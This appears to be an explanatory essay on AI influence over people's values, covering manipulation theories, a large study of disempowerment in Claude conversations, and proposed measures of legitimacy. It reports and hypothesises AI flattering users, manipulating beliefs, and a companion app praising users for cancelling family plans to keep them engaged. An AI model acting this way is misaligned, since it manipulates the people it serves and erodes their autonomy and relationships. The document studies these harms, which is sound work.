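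Disclosure may not help much either. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that a system can exert pressure through warmth, repetition and the order in which it presents options, so apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. Some people don't want AI to influence them at all. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or expected the AI to be biased.

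Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would bypass judgement altogether. A test that ruled out only such influence would be too lenient, because it would allow guilt trips, which work partly through what their target thinks. Ruling out every appeal to emotion would be too strict, because that would include a frightening film about texting while driving. Wording is a harder case. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. A chatbot has to choose some wording, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't excuse exploiting the effect. Similarly, passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to push a rival out of the door.

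*Interpersonal Manipulation* holds that counterexamples have badly undermined the definitions of manipulation that rely on hidden influence, subverted autonomy or bypassed rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the philosopher Michael Klenk's view that manipulation is a kind of negligence: influencing people without caring whether the method shows them reasons. This view is useful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to intend deception. A company that trained its chatbot to win approval, and never checked why users agreed with it, might be negligent in this way.

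Another test is whether people had alternatives to the AI and could stop using it. People without alternatives may no longer want what they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A woman who can't afford a therapist may come to prefer a chatbot, but her preference doesn't show that she would have chosen it if she could have afforded a therapist.

Alternatives can also lose their appeal while still being available. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that when AI flatters its users, their conversations with other people come to feel harder and less satisfying over time. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds that such support shifts people's preferences even when they haven't chosen it.

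A change in values can be legitimate even if it is irreversible. Having a child changes many people's values, and parents can't undo it, yet hardly anyone thinks their new values are less their own.

### Asking people who have already changed

Asking people whether they approve of how their values have changed is simple but unreliable, because they would answer using values that AI may have given them. A blog post from Cardiff University describes a similar puzzle about big decisions. Someone deciding whether to become a parent may expect a child to change their values, so it is unclear whether they should decide by their present values or their later ones. Neither choice always seems right. A man who gave up racism would once have disapproved of his later tolerance, and a cult member approves of the cult after joining it.

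The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for political power should not be the product of that same power, as Aytac (2022) describes it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. Aytac argues that this principle conflicts with Williams's other commitments. Williams was also writing about coercion, which chatbots rarely use. But under a similar rule for AI, approval produced by AI would not be evidence that its influence was acceptable.

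Applied strictly, that rule would also count against schools, since people who can read approve of literacy partly because somebody taught them to read. A more workable version is to check whether people still approve of the change after spending time away from the AI and hearing someone else make the best case against it.

Sahoo argues that safeguards that rely on people's objections won't be enough if people don't experience a cultural change as a loss. This may be true, but it could make the claim of disempowerment impossible to refute if people's objections count as evidence that AI has harmed them and their approval counts as evidence that it has captured them.

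Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people, before their exposure to AI grows, which methods of influence they would accept. They might ask about an AI that gives arguments on both sides, or one that praises people for choosing one side. People's views on such methods probably depend less on how much they value independence. Researchers could later compare what the AI did with what people had said they would accept. This lets people's earlier views count in judging the method without letting those views rule out the result.

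### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues in January 2026, was the first large-scale attempt to look for disempowerment in everyday AI use. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values.

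The study gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by leading her to think the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above nature. Or she could send a public comment the AI drafted that doesn't reflect her position. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their values, so someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

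A transcript rarely reveals a person's authentic values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could disempower someone. For value judgements, the sign was that the user handed moral questions over to the AI. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors, gives these approximate rates:

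| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A population that used chatbots mainly for personal advice would have much higher overall rates.

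The severe rates are also less certain than they look. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one in 4,000 harmless conversations as severe, about half of its severe ratings for value judgements would be mistakes.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had been realized. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. The distorted actions typically involved someone sending a relative or romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, then regretting it because the message hadn't felt like their own.

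The study found no cases of distorted value judgements in its sample, but this is little evidence about whether AI changes values. The method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret. The definition also compares people's judgements with their own values, so once an AI has changed those values, the new judgements match them. The study would therefore probably miss a lasting shift in values, though it can detect people acting against the values they hold.

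Most of these users had asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should do, and they rarely pushed back. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if people can't see the influence on them.

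In the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, since the people who give ratings may also have changed.

The study counts conversations and doesn't follow people from one to the next. At the rates in the table, someone who has 400 conversations a year would have about two with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements. The effect on a population's values could be quite different if everyone has two than if a small minority has hundreds.

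### How acceptable changes could add up

*Who's in Charge?* notes that the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, with which it shares two authors, could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A society might have less influence over its culture than before even if everyone in it reasons well, endorses their new values and has other sources of advice.

Shared errors could cause this. Suppose every adviser slightly overstates or understates the merits of independence, which typically shifts a client's values by 0.1 SD in one direction or the other. If a country's people are spread across 10,000 unconnected advisers, most of the errors cancel out, and the national average typically moves by about 0.1 / √10,000 = 0.001 SD. If everyone consults the same AI model, the average moves by 0.1 SD, a hundred times as much. Each person's adviser is no worse than before, but one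 company's training decisions can now shift the whole country's average values.

People's free choices can also reduce each other's options. *Who's in Charge?* describes someone who values deep friendships and works at them, but can't sustain them because other people have different priorities. If many people chose to spend their evenings with a chatbot, she would have fewer potential friends, even if AI had never influenced her.

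Limiting how much AI may change each person would not prevent this. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing people's expected preferences under an AI system with those expected under a baseline, and capping both the total difference over time and the shift in any one step. Such caps could catch an AI that was rapidly changing one user. But a shift of 0.05 SD would fall within almost any cap, even if everyone in the country moved the same way. A strict cap could also stop someone from changing their mind because of one very good argument.

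Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the worst systems relied on people, which left people with some influence and limited how long a ruinous system could last. They don't claim that people's wishes always prevailed, and they point out that ideologies have driven people to murder and even genocide. Their argument therefore survives the obvious objection that societies never controlled their cultures. Nobody voted for the decline of religion, and kings, churches and advertisers have long had more influence than everyone else.

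The reply rebuts the view that societies used to choose their values, but not the claim that culture depended on people's participation and may stop depending on it. Sahoo calls the protection this dependence gave people weak but real, and a culture can be cruel for centuries without collapsing.

Surveys of individual values can't show whether a culture still depends on people, so researchers need separate measures. The first four in this table are the parts of Sahoo's index:

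| Collective marker | What to record |
|---|---|
| Production | How much of the most widely consumed culture people mainly created |
| Selection | How many decisions about what reaches an audience people make |
| Participation | How much people talk and create with each other rather than with AI |
| Diversity | The range of languages, styles and values in what AI makes and selects, relative to human culture |
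| Power to object | Whether communities can change or refuse an AI system, and how often they succeed |

The last row draws on *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), which argues that there should be recognised ways to challenge important decisions, and that an AI's decision can lack legitimacy even when it is correct.

Sahoo's index is a weighted sum of component scores, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. If the production score fell from 0.8 to 0.4 while the diversity score rose from 0.4 to 0.8, with equal weights, the index would stay the same. Sahoo also proposes a review whenever any one score falls by more than a set amount within a year, which would catch the drop in production.

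### Turning the tests into measurements

Researchers can't observe legitimacy, but they can look for signs of it in the people whose values have changed:

| Marker | How to measure it | Warning sign | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Ask people whether AI influenced them, and check their chat histories | People deny an influence that an experiment has shown | Much harmless influence also goes unnoticed |
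| Reasons given | Ask why the value matters to them, and have judges rate the answers without knowing who used AI | People give no reason, or one that doesn't fit their lives | People can invent good reasons afterwards |
| Persistence after disclosure | Tell a random half of users how the AI tried to influence them | The shift shrinks among those who know | A shift can also persist out of habit |
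| Reversal when access ends | Pay a random half of users to stop for six months | Their values move back | Indoctrination can last too |
| Interests served | Compare what users and the company gained | The company gained and users lost | Manipulation can benefit its target |

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) explains that people under hidden influence attribute their behaviour to their own motives. When asked, they may sincerely deny being influenced, so the first test needs an experiment or a chat history to compare with their answers.

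For the disclosure test, researchers could adapt the design of *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics. Participants rate how true eight statements are and how confident they feel, then exchange seven to ten messages with an AI. Both conditions use the same manipulative AI, so a difference in results can't be due to a different AI. A values study would replace these ratings with a values questionnaire and reveal the tactics only after people's values had shifted.

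The last marker is supporting evidence at most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. A friend who manipulated her into staying away would serve her interests and perhaps support her autonomy, but finding another way to help would still seem better.

Suppose two services each raise the importance that their users place on independence by 0.10 SD. One is a city's free careers chatbot. It gives arguments for and against moving away, names its sources and suggests talking to relatives. The other is a companion app whose maker earns more the longer people talk to it. When users mention plans with their families, the app praises those who cancel them. Researchers might find this:

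| | Careers chatbot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say that it influenced them | 70% | 15% |
| Users whose reasons fit their own lives, according to judges | 65% | 20% |
| Shift after users learn how it influenced them | 0.09 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Shift six months after access ends | 0.08 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Who gained | Users, who found more suitable jobs | The maker, while users saw less of their friends |

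A values survey taken while each group was using its service would show no difference between the two shifts. The other measurements suggest that most of the careers chatbot's users had found reasons they could accept as their own, while the shift among the app's users depended on the app continuing to praise them and on their not knowing why it did.

Detecting such differences takes large samples. By the earlier formula, detecting the app's fall from 0.10 to 0.03 SD after disclosure would take about 3,200 users who were told and 3,200 who weren't. With samples that size, the margin of error would be about ±0.05 SD, so the careers chatbot's fall to 0.09 SD could easily be due to chance.

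Researchers also have to read the markers together. If the app's shift had stayed at 0.10 SD after access ended, it would have passed the reversal test. But most of its users couldn't give a reason for the change that fitted their lives and didn't know the app had influenced them, so a lasting shift would be more worrying than a temporary one.

The careers chatbot could still weaken the city's influence over its own culture. Suppose the city had closed its careers office because the chatbot was cheaper. Young people would have fewer alternatives, and if the company supplying the model changed it, the advice on leaving home would change for all of them at once. To find out whether that mattered, researchers would have to ask who in the city could notice the change, object to it and switch to something else.
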